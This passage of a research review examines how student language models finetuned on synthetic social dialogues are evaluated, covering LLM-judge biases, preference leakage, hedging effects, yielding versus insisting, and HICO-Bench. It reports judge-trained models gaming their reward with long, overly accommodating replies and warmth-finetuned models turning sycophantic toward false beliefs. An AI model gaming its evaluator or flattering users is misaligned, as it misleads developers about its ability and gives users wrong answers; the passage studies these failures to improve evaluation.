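The student had almost caught up with its teacher in GPT-4's ratings, but was still about a point behind in human ratings. It gained 2.46 points in GPT-4's ratings and 1.40 in the human ones, or 57% as much. *Sotopia-RL* also reports an improvement that was about half as large in human ratings as in GPT-4's.

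Most of the gap between GPT-4's ratings and the human ratings opened during behaviour cloning, when the student imitated GPT-4. This step raised GPT-4's ratings by 1.57 points but the human ratings by only 0.66. Adding self-reinforcement raised GPT-4's ratings by another 0.89 points and the human ratings by 0.74, so the human raters confirmed most of that gain.

These results are all uncertain because there were only 28 conversations per model. Wang and colleagues' test of the gain in human ratings gives a p-value of 0.059, and their figures imply a 95% interval from about −0.1 to 2.9 points. The human ratings alone therefore don't show that the student got better at reaching its goals, but they don't rule out a gain as large as the one in GPT-4's ratings. The human ratings may also look more consistent than they were, because the researchers discarded and replaced about 20% of them, for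 example when two raters differed by more than 5 points on the goal score.

People saw clearer changes on some of the other dimensions:

| Human rating | Before finetuning | After both stages | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believability | 5.25 | 7.30 | +2.05 | 0.019 |
| Relationship | −0.64 | 1.27 | +1.91 | below 0.001 |
| Social rules | −1.57 | −0.46 | +1.11 | 0.004 |
| Material benefits | 0.09 | 0.18 | +0.09 | 0.703 |
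| Knowledge | 1.23 | 1.09 | −0.14 | 0.568 |

The three clear improvements are in how the speaker behaves. The amount of money or information the speaker got out of the conversation hardly changed. A student model that had learned only a better interaction style would produce this pattern.

But the untrained Mistral was very poor at holding a conversation. In a separate test, about a character who wants to injure someone, it stayed engaged in only two of nine conversations. In the other seven, either it did nothing for at least half of its turns or the conversation ended within four turns. A model has to keep talking before it can negotiate, so the rise in believability may reflect a basic ability that it lacked before. Many SOTOPIA tasks also involve no money, which limits how far the rating for material benefits can move.

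The partner's ratings are another reason for doubt. Human raters gave GPT-3.5-turbo 2.98 on its own goal when it talked to the untrained Mistral and 5.55 when it talked to the trained student, which got 4.29. When GPT-4 took the student's place, it got 5.25 and its partner got 3.64. Wang and colleagues think the trained student reaches more agreements that satisfy both sides, but a student that gives way too easily could produce the same ratings.

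In one kind of task, the student clearly failed to pick up its teacher's skill. Each character had to reveal a secret without letting the other know whose secret it was. GPT-4 managed this by presenting the secret as something it had heard or as a story about a friend. After behaviour cloning, the student usually didn't mention the secret, and when it did, it gave away that the secret was its own. The researchers based this finding on their own reading of ten set-ups, which didn't include the student that had completed both training stages.

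### When the same model teaches and judges

A judge that chooses the training data should become less reliable on the student it helped to train. As in the earlier reward formula, let the judge's rating be $J = k + b\,m$, where $k$ stands for pursuit of the goal and $m$ for manner. Let the human rating be $H = k + c\,m$, so that people give manner a weight of $c$ instead of $b$. Suppose also that $k$ and $m$ are independent and normally distributed with the same variance. If the developers select conversations that the judge rates $\Delta$ above average, then on average

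$$\Delta k = \frac{\Delta}{1+b^2}, \qquad \Delta m = \frac{b\,\Delta}{1+b^2}.$$

A student that learns to talk like the selected conversations gains $\Delta$ in the judge's ratings, but the gap between judge and people grows by

$$(b-c)\,\Delta m = \frac{b\,(b-c)}{1+b^2}\,\Delta.$$

If the judge weights manner as heavily as the goal ($b = 1$) and people weight it half as heavily ($c = 0.5$), the human rating rises only three quarters as much as the judge's. If people weight manner as heavily as the judge does, the two ratings rise equally, even though half of the selected advantage is still manner. Agreement between people and a judge alone therefore doesn't show that a student has learned a skill.

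Selection can't fully explain the SOTOPIA-π result, because the gap grew most when GPT-4 had also written the conversations the student learned from. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether judges favour students trained on text the judges wrote. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, then finetuned separate copies of Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B on each set of answers. The three teachers then judged the students against one another.

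Let $W_{ij}$ be the share of comparisons that student $i$ wins when teacher $j$ is the judge. Li and colleagues calculate how far a student's win rate under its own teacher exceeds the average of the two judges:

$$\frac{W_{ii} - A_{ij}}{A_{ij}}, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{W_{ii} + W_{ij}}{2}.$$

If a student wins 60% of comparisons judged by its own teacher and 40% of those judged by the other judge, the excess is 20%. The leakage score is the average of this excess for the two students being compared. For Mistral-7B, the score was 23.6% between GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% between Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% between GPT-4o and Llama. The results for Qwen were similar, so the bias is common but doesn't affect every pair of models.

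The judges couldn't reliably identify which answers came from their own students. But a small classifier told the three students' answers apart with 82.4% accuracy, so each teacher had left recognisable traces in its student's writing.

To see which traces mattered, the researchers had another model rewrite the answers while keeping their meaning. Neutralising the style reduced the leakage score between GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, and between Llama and Gemini from 18.8% to 14.6%. Changing only the wording made less difference. Style therefore explains a good part of the bias, though the rewriting may have left some traces or changed the content slightly.

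SOTOPIA-π had several of the features that made the bias worse in Li and colleagues' experiments. The smallest students showed the most leakage. The leakage score was 23.6% with SFT and 5.2% with DPO. It fell to 8.9% when the judge was a different model from the teacher's series, and to 2.8% when the judge came from an older series by the same company. Bias was lowest on mathematical questions and higher on subjective ones. Li and colleagues studied answers to single prompts, however, so the effect may be larger or smaller in a long negotiation.

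A judge model's assessments and people's can move in opposite directions when training directly optimises the judge's score. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained Qwen-2.5-3B to predict what someone would say next in an everyday conversation. The judge, another copy of the same model, compared each reply with what the person had actually said and rewarded similar meaning and complete information. The reward rose to about 1.4 out of 2, or to 1.8 when the trained model could reason before replying.

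Two people then compared 100 replies from each model with the real human replies, without knowing which was which. They never preferred a reply from either of the judge-trained students. The model before finetuning won 36.5% of its comparisons, and SFT on the real replies raised that to 47.25%.

The judge-trained students wrote long, overly accommodating replies that repeated what the other person had said, asked needless clarifying questions, or put several alternative replies in parentheses. Adding a reward for suitable length only led to other tricks. The judge was a very small model, and the same tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5. Still, people saw through an agreeable style that had fooled the judge, at least when it was this exaggerated.

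### What judges respond to in a conversation

More capable judges can still struggle with social dialogue. Samanta, Shohan and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance: LLM-as-a-Judge Fails to Evaluate Multi-Party Social Dialogue*, compared the verdicts of models including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Flash with those of people, for conversations among several speakers. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

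$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases in which judge and human agree, and $p_e$ is the share in which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each verdict. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The judges' kappas ranged from 0.11 to 0.17. If there were two possible verdicts and everyone used both equally often, that would mean agreement in 56% to 59% of cases, compared with 50% by chance.

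People also disagree with each other about social conversations, so even a good judge's agreement with them wouldn't reach 1. But Wang and colleagues' raters reached 0.60 on goals, measured with a version of kappa that treats all verdicts as equally likely. The raters agreed in 80% of cases, apparently after the researchers had grouped the ratings into two classes. Their task was easier, with only two speakers, and the researchers had already replaced the worst disagreements.

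Samanta and colleagues changed the conversations in controlled ways to find out what the judges were responding to. The judges noticed when a conversation drifted far off topic, but they preferred utterances in the style of an AI assistant to natural dialogue. The researchers conclude that the judges act as "style classifiers". This is a particular problem for students trained on synthetic dialogues, because their teachers are usually AI assistants. Such a student could score higher just by sounding more like its teacher, even where a real friend or customer would say something shorter and less polished.

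Model-based scores can also rise quickly with ordinary finetuning. In *The Oracle Has Spoken*, Chen, Babkin and colleagues (2025) finetuned five open Pythia models, ranging from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used 10,000 conversations from each of three datasets, some written by people and some by ChatGPT. GPT-4 and two models built for evaluation, UniEval and Themis, scored the results.

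Finetuning raised the 1.4-billion-parameter model's score for recognising the user's intention, as judged by GPT-4, from 1.06 to 6.37. Its score for keeping to the context, as judged by Themis on a five-point scale, rose from 1.06 to 3.93. The finetuned models' naturalness scores from UniEval levelled off early, at 0.67 for 410 million parameters and 0.72 for 6.9 billion. Meanwhile, the average score on general benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning fell slightly.

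Some of the rise must be real, because the models had never learned to converse. A model straight from pretraining tends to continue a user's text instead of answering it, so learning to take turns is a large improvement. The scores are less useful for telling which conversational abilities improved, because each judge's four ratings were strongly correlated. GPT-4's ratings of turn-taking, intention, discourse structure and references to earlier mentions correlated at 0.90 to 0.99 across individual answers, and Themis's ratings correlated at 0.83 to 0.93. The correlations between the two judges were only moderate.

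All aspects of dialogue may improve together, or each judge's ratings may all reflect one general impression. GPT-4 gave all its ratings in response to a single prompt, which could encourage the latter, but Themis rated each aspect separately and its scores still moved together. A general impression may also shape the ratings in SOTOPIA, where one judge rates all seven dimensions at once. If so, a warm speaker's higher goal rating could partly reflect warmth that the judge also rewarded under another dimension.

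In *Style Over Substance: Evaluation Biases for Large Language Models*, Wu and Aji (2025) had crowd workers, experts and language models compare machine-generated answers that contained deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. When the raters scored several dimensions separately, the language models judged factual accuracy much better, but the crowd workers didn't improve significantly.

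The bias also affects comparisons between training methods. *Style Outweighs Substance* tested whether methods that judges favour also do better on concrete measures of safety, knowledge and instruction following. The judges' preferences didn't correlate with these measures, and the judges gave more weight to style than to factual accuracy.

### Length, hedging and confidence

People don't always notice these problems either. Crowd workers in the Gudibande study, for example, gave high ratings to models trained to imitate ChatGPT, despite the models' poor factual accuracy. How much a persuasive manner sways people seems to depend on what they can check.

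*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested this with 2,000 answers to factual questions. For each answer, the researchers made one version with a phrase expressing confidence and one with a phrase expressing doubt. The content stayed the same, and the judges had the correct answer in front of them. This table shows how many of GPT-4's correct answers two judges accepted:

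| Judge | No added phrase | Confident phrase | Hedging phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |

The smaller judge rejected about half of the correct answers when they included a hedge. It also rejected more of the wrong answers when they were hedged (87.2% instead of 46.8%), which suggests that it treated hedging as a sign of error. The larger judge was much less affected. A confident phrase didn't help with either judge, so in this test an overconfident student would have benefited mainly from leaving out hedges.

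When judges had to choose between two models' answers, adding hedges to the stronger model's answers switched over 30% of their preferences to the weaker model. Human raters weren't swayed by the hedges. Sadasivan's first judge made the opposite mistake and gave a student credit for hedging whether or not it was appropriate. Either mistake would mislead someone who wants to know whether a student has learned when to hedge.

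People are easier to influence when they don't know the answer. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) compared advice that people and language models gave to quiz-takers. The human advisers used about 40% more hedging words, while the models used many more emphatic words. The researchers suggest that quiz-takers trusted a confident, emphatic style more, although this could backfire when they already knew the advice was wrong. The two kinds of advice also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tone.

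A test with a longer conversation might give a different result from a single rating. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reviews research finding that confident speakers are persuasive at first but lose credibility when they turn out to be wrong, while hedged statements preserve trust better. A rater who reads one transcript and cannot check its claims sees the speaker's confidence before any errors come to light.

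*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that people relied too much on firmly worded answers in several languages, and that GPT-4o's apparent confidence varied by language. Strong expressions made up 80% of its expressions of certainty or doubt in Mandarin and 42% in English, while 59% of those in Japanese were hedges. A student model trained on GPT-4o's dialogues could therefore learn a different level of confidence in each language, and its ratings could differ between languages for that reason alone.

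Length is harder to assess, because a longer reply may contain more useful information. *SIT-Eval* (2026) cites earlier evidence that GPT-4, as a judge, prefers verbose answers. In Wu and Aji's study, people penalised answers that were too short, but human raters rejected all the long replies that Gandhi and colleagues' judge had rewarded. Raters would need to see the same arguments at different lengths to show whether the *Sotopia-RL* student gained from longer utterances or better arguments.

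### Whether better judges solve the problem

Defenders of automatic judging reply that these are faults of particular judges and prompts, and that developers can correct them. Some evidence already discussed supports this, since the strict judges in *SocialRL* and in Jiang and colleagues' medical study led to broadly the same conclusions as people did.

A few human ratings can also make a large difference. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (Lu, Jeuring and Gatt, 2025) used a negotiation exercise from a company that makes communication training software. For each of 23 turns, 38 people rated the scripted human reply and one from a finetuned 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Gemini 2.0 Flash then rated the same replies.

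Without examples in the prompt, Gemini's ratings of overall quality had a correlation of 0.52 with the human ratings. The correlation was 0.63 for replies that people wrote but −0.001 for replies that the model wrote. When Lu and colleagues added six examples with human ratings to the prompt, the correlation for the model's replies rose to about 0.66.

This is encouraging, but the examples came from the same conversation as the test, and with only 23 model-written replies, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8. In the first scenario, people had noticed that the model's replies got worse relative to the scripted ones as the conversation went on. The calibrated judge's scores on three other scenarios gave some support to this pattern, but the difference between the two trends was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.067).

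Li and colleagues compared several ways to correct a judge's bias towards its own student. They took pairs of answers that people had already judged, each including one from a student of GPT-4, and measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly chose its student's answer than wrongly rejected it. The difference was 17.8 percentage points at first. When the prompt also told the judge to be fair, the difference was 18.3 points. Having the judge reason step by step reduced it to 15.6. Estimating the bias on a separate set of examples and adjusting the scores afterwards reduced it to 7.3, less than half the original difference.

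*Amulet* (Ramnath, Mudgil and colleagues, 2025) has the judge identify what each turn does, such as making a request or giving feedback, and check whether the reply follows basic principles of conversation. This improved accuracy on four sets of human preferences. But the human raters may have favoured a certain style, so a judge can match their preferences better without becoming better at recognising skill.

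*SIT-Eval* tests whether a judge can tell correct tutoring from incorrect in dialogues with known outcomes before using it to assess AI tutors. This standard depends less on taste. For negotiation, the test dialogues could include a rude buyer who stays within the budget and a charming one who overspends.

Whatever the standard, the calibration examples need to include conversations by finetuned students. Both SOTOPIA-π and the negotiation exercise show that a judge can agree well with people in general and still misjudge the model under test. Developers also need to repeat the check after each round of training against the judge, since a student can learn new ways to get high scores from it, as Gandhi and colleagues' student did.

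Calibrating a judge to human ratings also brings in the raters' own preferences. In the negotiation exercise, people's ratings of a reply's overall quality correlated most strongly with how interesting they found it (0.66), then with how well it fitted the context (0.57) and how natural it was (0.50). None of these ratings measured whether a reply helped the speaker get a better deal.

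## How agreeing or insisting can raise task scores without new ability

Scoring against an answer key removes the judge's preferences from the score, but interaction style can still raise it. When two speakers must settle on one answer, the result depends on what each knows and on who gives way. A student model may therefore score higher on such a task after learning only to agree more readily or insist more firmly.

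Suppose a student and a partner answer the same questions and succeed when they agree on the right answer. The student is right 60% of the time. The partner's accuracy is independent of the student's, and is 70% in one version and 40% in the other.

| Student | Partner | Success if partner is right 70% of the time | Success if partner is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never changes its answer | Never changes its answer | 42% | 24% |
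| Always yields | Keeps its answer | 70% | 40% |
| Always insists | Always yields | 60% | 60% |
| Recognises the right answer whenever either has it | Accepts the right answer | 88% | 76% |

The first figure, 42%, is the share of questions that both speakers get right (0.6 × 0.7). The last row counts every question that at least one speaker gets right, which is 1 − 0.4 × 0.3 = 88% with the better partner. If a student that used to hold firm starts always yielding to the better partner, the score rises from 42% to 70%, even though the student has learned nothing about the questions.

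The same holds for habits in between. Let $s$ and $p$ be the student's and the partner's accuracy. Let the student yield in a share $y$ of disagreements, whoever is right, while the partner accepts the student's answer in the rest. The chance of success is

$$P = sp + (1-s)\,p\,y + s\,(1-p)(1-y),$$

and it changes with $y$ at the rate $p - s$. Yielding 10 percentage points more often adds 1 point with the better partner and costs 2 points with the worse one. For any $y$, the result lies between $s$ and $p$, so a fixed habit can't explain a pair that beats both speakers' own accuracy. When the speakers are copies of one model, as in Ni and colleagues' training conversations, $s = p$ and yielding gains nothing over a single copy.

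The example assumes that each speaker starts with one answer and that talking produces no new ones. It also assumes that the speakers' errors are independent, although models trained on similar text often make the same mistakes. If both speakers are right on a share $q$ of the questions, the scores in the four rows become $q$, $p$, $s$ and $s + p - q$. With the better partner and $q$ = 55%, the pair whose speakers never change their answers gets 55%, and the pair that recognises every right answer gets only 75%.

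Changing the partner shows whether a student's policy is to yield or to insist. A yielding student's score drops from 70% to 40% when its partner is right less often. An insisting student scores 60% with partners that yield, but only 42% or 24% with partners that don't. An experimenter therefore has to vary both how often the partner is right and how easily it yields. Ni and colleagues' assertiveness measure can't replace this test, because it doesn't take into account which answer is right.

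### Partners that agree too easily

Insisting works better when the partner gives in too easily, as language models playing users often do. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2025) studied this in *DIAL*, using a mental health chatbot from Slingshot AI. Models given only instructions to act as the chatbot's users were unrealistically compliant and exposed fewer of its faults than real users did.

To make simulated users more realistic, the researchers finetuned Llama-3.3-70B on real users' messages and trained a second model to tell simulated conversations from real ones. They then used DPO to train the simulator to favour the messages that the second model rated most realistic. Across 14 versions of the chatbot, the correlation between fault rates with simulated users and with real users was 0.53 after supervised finetuning alone and 0.82 after two rounds of DPO training.

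They also tried the method on MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations about tasks like booking hotels and restaurants. The system that answered the user stayed the same, but its success rate fell from 98.3% with the SFT user to 93.0% with the most realistic one. The evaluation software counts a conversation as a success if the simulated user considers it complete, and doesn't check the answers against the database. Zhu and colleagues suggest that excessive compliance may have inflated the higher figure. This is plausible, but they had no real users to compare with in this test.

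*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares how 31 language models and 451 people played the user in the same 165 tasks, with the same agent. The models gave more information at the start, pushed back less when something went wrong, and often rated the agent more favourably than people did.

An agent's success rate also depends on which model plays the user. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), the rate for a GPT-4o agent differed by nearly 9 percentage points between simulated users based on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.5.

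### Training models to reach agreement

Some developers train directly for agreement. In *Learning to Negotiate*, Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026) gave two copies of Qwen3-14B a dilemma and opposing objectives, such as spending as little as possible and buying the best resources available. The copies talked for up to seven turns, and GPT-4o-mini decided whether they had agreed on a concrete plan. If so, it scored the final solution from 0 to 5 for "Collective Agency", an objective that combines knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality; otherwise the score was 0. Reinforcement learning then updated one copy, while the other was a frozen version of the same model.

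During training, the agreement rate on the evaluation set rose from about 91% to 97%, and the average number of rounds fell from about 2.3 to 1.9. So the model got better at reaching agreements with a copy of itself, as judged by GPT-4o-mini. These figures don't measure how well the agreements served the two objectives. The reward depended on the dilemma and the final solution, so a speaker could drop its own objective without necessarily losing points.

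Scoring failed talks as zero also makes weak compromises look better. The method compares eight conversations about the same dilemma by subtracting their mean reward from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If four conversations score 4 and four score 3, each of the weaker four gets −1, which discourages it. If one of the weaker four instead ends without agreement and scores 0, the other three get about −0.1. Training then mostly discourages the failure and hardly distinguishes a weak compromise from an average one.

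Some evidence suggests that the solutions improved. GPT-5.2, which took no part in the training, judged whether the trained model's solutions resolved the conflict better than the original model's. The trained model won 57.1% of these comparisons with the most predictable text generation and 63.0% with more random generation.

But another result from the same study shows why speed of agreement is a poor measure. A model trained for Collective Agency without negotiating also agreed faster than the original, in 1.73 rounds instead of 2.13, but its solutions won only 39.8% of comparisons with the original's. Anantaprayoon and colleagues say that faster agreement may mean premature compromise.

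Agreement has some value as a measure. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) tests models that bargain on a user's behalf, and the models that made more deals tended to represent the user more faithfully, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The paper still cautions that a deal doesn't prove faithful representation. A correlation across existing models also may not hold for a model trained to make deals.

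Changing a model's role can expose a habit, just as changing its partner can. *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026) finetuned Qwen3-8B on 8,000 conversations from public collections in which the assistant always does the persuading. It then tested the model in the opposite role, where it held money that another model was trying to get. The original model gave away 12.4% of its money, and the finetuned model gave away 83.5%.

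The researchers link this to training data that contains almost no refusals. Synthetic dialogues could also contain very few if developers keep only successful conversations, since a refusal rarely counts as a success.

### Warmth and accuracy

A student can also become more willing to yield when its developers only want to change its tone. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations more warmly. They instructed it to reassure users and validate their feelings while preserving every fact, using a prompt printed in their preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025).

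They finetuned five models on the rewritten replies, from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o, and tested them on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35% across the tests. They also added remarks to the questions, including some that expressed false beliefs, such as "I think the answer is London" after a question about the capital of France.

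| What the user added to the question | Increase in errors after warmth finetuning (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration or deference | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Yielding to the user explains only part of the rise in errors. Errors rose by 11 points when the user stated a false belief, but they also rose by 7.4 points when there was no belief to agree with. About a third of the 11-point increase therefore seems to come from the false belief itself.

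Finetuning in general is unlikely to have caused the errors. As a control, the researchers rewrote the same replies in a cold style, direct and without emotion, and finetuned three of the models on them. The cold models' error rates ranged from 13 points below the original models' to 3 points above. The warm models gave shorter answers, but their error rates were still 7.0 points higher after adjusting for length. Instructing models to be warm, without finetuning, had a weaker and less consistent effect.

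The warm models scored about as well as before on MMLU and GSM8K, except that Llama-8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. A developer who ran only these benchmarks would have missed most of the problem. GPT-4o scored the answers in the main tests, and the researchers checked a sample of its scores against human ones. GPT-4o had also written the warm-style text, so if its scores were biased toward that style, the true loss would be larger than measured.

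A user with a false belief is like a partner in the worked example who is never right. Ibrahim and colleagues added only false beliefs, so we can't tell from their results whether warm models also accept correct suggestions more readily. If they do, the same finetuning could raise a pair's score when the partner is well informed.

The drawbacks of warmth finetuning may also depend on the training data. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, report that warmth finetuning makes models easier to trick into harmful answers, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues found similar refusal rates before and after. To test whether the weakness comes from warmth itself or from how the data is built, Cheung and Yang rewrite the users' messages to be disagreeable and pair them with warm, calming replies.

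*Kindness or Sycophancy?* uses bargaining and cooperative games to study how a model's empathy affects users' decisions. Optimal behaviour in these games is known, so the researchers can measure how far a user departs from it and whether the model's feedback reduces the error. Moderate empathy improved users' decisions, but too much became counterproductive sycophancy. The best amount varied with the user's emotional and cognitive state, so a student model that learned one fixed level of warmth would help some users less than others.

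### Debates between copies of one model

Agreement adds little when the speakers have the same weaknesses. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, had ten copies of a model answer each question, then read one another's reasoning and revise their answers twice. The most common answer became the team's. In a control condition, the copies revised twice without seeing one another's answers. The questions were arithmetic problems with unusually large numbers and exam questions on subjects like physics, logic and accounting.

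| Model and test | One copy, first answer | Team after debate | Team after revising alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, arithmetic | 25.6% | 58.8% | 61.0% |
| Ministral-3-8B, arithmetic | 24.7% | 20.7% | 48.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 19.7% | 39.3% | 41.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, exam questions | 57.3% | 60.7% | 66.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B, exam questions | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, exam questions | 46.0% | 45.0% | 47.7% |

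Debate seems to more than double Qwen's arithmetic score compared with a single first answer, but revising alone raised it slightly more, as did reading reasoning about unrelated problems (63.2%). Llama's scores after debate and after revising alone do not differ significantly. Ministral's arithmetic score collapsed, perhaps partly because answers were limited to 350 tokens. In a pilot, the same limit ruined many of Ministral's answers to the exam questions, and the researchers raised it only for those questions.

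Debate made the copies agree more. On the exam questions, 90.1% of Qwen's copies ended on the same answer after debating, compared with 81.7% after revising alone, but the debating team was right less often.

The copies' changes of mind were not all harmful. After reading the others' reasoning, Qwen's copies corrected 18.9% of their wrong exam answers and abandoned 12.9% of their right ones. Bertalanič and Fortuna call this net-constructive, but the two percentages apply to groups of different sizes. If a share $a$ of the copies is right beforehand, the change in accuracy is

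$$(1-a)\times 0.189 - a\times 0.129,$$

which is almost exactly zero at $a = 0.6$, close to these copies' accuracy. In arithmetic, the rates were 18.8% and 6.9%, so there the changes of mind did help.

The copies also had little basis for deciding whom to believe. In arithmetic, Qwen's debating copies stated an average confidence of 97.9% but were right only 56.1% of the time, and their confidence was just 2.4 points higher when they were right. Copies still tended to follow the most confident answer, which the researchers always listed first. Sadasivan's Gemma model had the same problem. A student debating such partners could win more arguments just by sounding more confident.

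Firmness can also improve answers. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023) describes models in debate as relatively "agreeable". Prompts that made them more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers. The prompts didn't change what the models knew, so the gain came from how they handled disagreement or from the extra reasoning in a longer debate.

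### When yielding is sensible

One could object that a student should defer to a partner who knows more. In the worked example, a student that can't tell which answer is right does best by deferring to the partner who is right 70% of the time, so it would be odd to call this a fault of style.

The reply is correct about a single partner, but the student should then stop deferring when a partner is right only 40% of the time. A student that works out whom to trust scores 70% with the better partner and 60% with the worse one, for an average of 65%. A student that always yields averages 55%, and one that always insists averages 60%, even if every partner gives way. Knowing whom to trust is a skill because the student's behaviour changes with the partner's accuracy, but a test with only one partner can't distinguish this skill from a habit of yielding.

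Nath and Krishnaswamy (2025), in *Learning "Partner-Aware" Collaborators in Multi-Party Collaboration*, tried to train students to judge each suggestion on its merits. One of their tasks is a classic logic puzzle. Four cards show U, S, 8 and 9, and the players must choose which to turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The right choice is U and 9. In their example, the student has chosen only U, and its partner suggests adding 8. Agreeing doesn't help, because any letter behind the 8 would fit the rule, but holding firm leaves out the 9.

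Their method, Interruptible Collaborative Roleplayer (ICR), trains the student to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}[U] - \lambda_1 D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid h,a)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid h,a)\big) - \lambda_2 D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid h,a)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid h',a)\big),$$

where $U$ is the reward for the task, $h$ is the conversation so far and $a$ is the partner's suggestion. The second term keeps the student $\pi$ close to a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ finetuned on GPT-4o's conversations. In the third term, $h'$ is the same conversation with a note saying that the suggestion will definitely not help.

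The third term penalises the student for responding differently when it reads that note. By itself, this would encourage the student to ignore its partner, so the task reward has to encourage it to take its partner into account. The best value of $\lambda_2$ was 0.2. With 0.01, the student was worse at telling helpful suggestions from misleading ones, and with 1.0 it stuck to its own position and did worse on the task.

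The students were Llama-3-8B models, one for each method, and each took part in 100 conversations on the card task. In one version, the speakers could only choose from a list of positions, such as supporting or opposing a card, so they couldn't earn points through fluent wording.

| Training | Card task, free conversation | Card task, fixed list of positions |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on GPT-4o's conversations | 0.71 | 0.68 |
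| DPO | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning (PPO) | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| ICR | 0.88 | 0.85 |

The student that only imitated GPT-4o's conversations scored lowest in both versions. The researchers also report that, in early experiments, rewarding consensus often made the students less correct, which is a reason to be wary of rewards like the one in *Learning to Negotiate*.

In the second task, players use a balance to work out the weights of coloured blocks. ICR scored 14.06 in free conversation, compared with 9.56 for the next best method. The score is the share of correct statements multiplied by the number of statements the players agree on. A pair that agreed on twice as many statements with the same accuracy would double its score, so the larger lead doesn't necessarily mean better judgement.

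All the students worked with the same partner, a GPT-4o model with fixed instructions. A student could have learned how much to trust that partner in general without learning to judge its individual suggestions. Nath and Krishnaswamy say future work should vary the partner.

*Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tests its trained buyer against sellers who beg, refuse to move or insult it. The buyer kept a positive surplus against all three, so it clearly hadn't learned to give way under pressure. Against the insulting seller, it scored 0.501, compared with 0.139 for the best reasoning model. But a habit of insisting would also protect the buyer from begging and insults, so it would need to be tested with sellers to whom it should concede.

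*TERMS-Bench* (2026) has a wider range of partners, with six scripted types that differ in how much their offers respond to the other side's recent behaviour and in whether their wording is a reliable clue to their real position. The wording never changes the offer. A buyer that relies on a friendly tone should therefore do worse with partners whose tone reveals nothing about their limit.

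## Whether the gains hold when the outcome is checked

If finetuning on synthetic dialogues teaches a student model to coordinate, the plans it agrees to should fit the facts more often. *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* introduced HICO-Bench in October 2026, which tests this on 180 everyday tasks such as dividing a bill or booking shared equipment.

### Two versions of the same request

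In the researchers' main example, Maya asks her colleague Leo for help with tomorrow's client pitch. Both know that Maya is due to present and that Leo may take her place only if she can't attend. Only Maya knows whether she can attend and what help she wants.

The two versions of the scenario differ only in whether Maya can attend. If she can, she should present while Leo reviews her budget slide. If she can't, Leo should present. No plan is right in both versions. If Leo always says "Don't worry, I'll take over", he sounds supportive but is wrong when Maya can attend.

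After the conversation, each speaker fills in a form with its version of the agreed plan, without seeing the other's form. A program counts the plan as feasible if the forms match and the plan meets both speakers' private conditions.

The speakers could still write down the right plan after a conversation that settled on a different one. An LLM judge therefore checks the conversation and both forms for four faults: an uncorrected factual error, such as a speaker claiming authority they lack; repetition without progress; a form that contradicts what the speakers agreed; and formatting text that leaks into the dialogue. A conversation with none of these faults has integrity, and a verified success needs both integrity and a feasible plan.

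Agreeing isn't always right. In another scenario, a business owner, Avery, asks a consultant, Blair, for an extra hour of review. In one version, Blair may approve up to two hours. In the other, Blair may not approve any and should refer the request to the agency lead, so a consultant who habitually says yes fails.

Write $V(w, c) = 1$ if plan $c$ works in version $w$, and 0 if it doesn't. Since no plan works in both versions,

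$$V(w_0, c) + V(w_1, c) \le 1,$$

so a speaker who always settles on the same plan succeeds at most half the time.

A model can still pass both versions with some fixed habits. Maya has the fact that matters, so if Leo accepts whatever she proposes, he'll do well as long as she asks for the right thing. HICO-Bench tests each model in both roles, so this habit hurts a model's results more. When the same model plays Maya, it may accept Leo's offer to take over even when she can present.

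### High ratings and failed plans

The researchers tested thirteen models on 240 tasks each (60 scenarios, each with two versions and two roles), with an untrained Qwen3-8B as the partner. A judge also rated goal completion on SOTOPIA's 0 to 10 scale. Of the 2,806 conversations it rated 8 or higher, 1,010 (36%) weren't verified successes.

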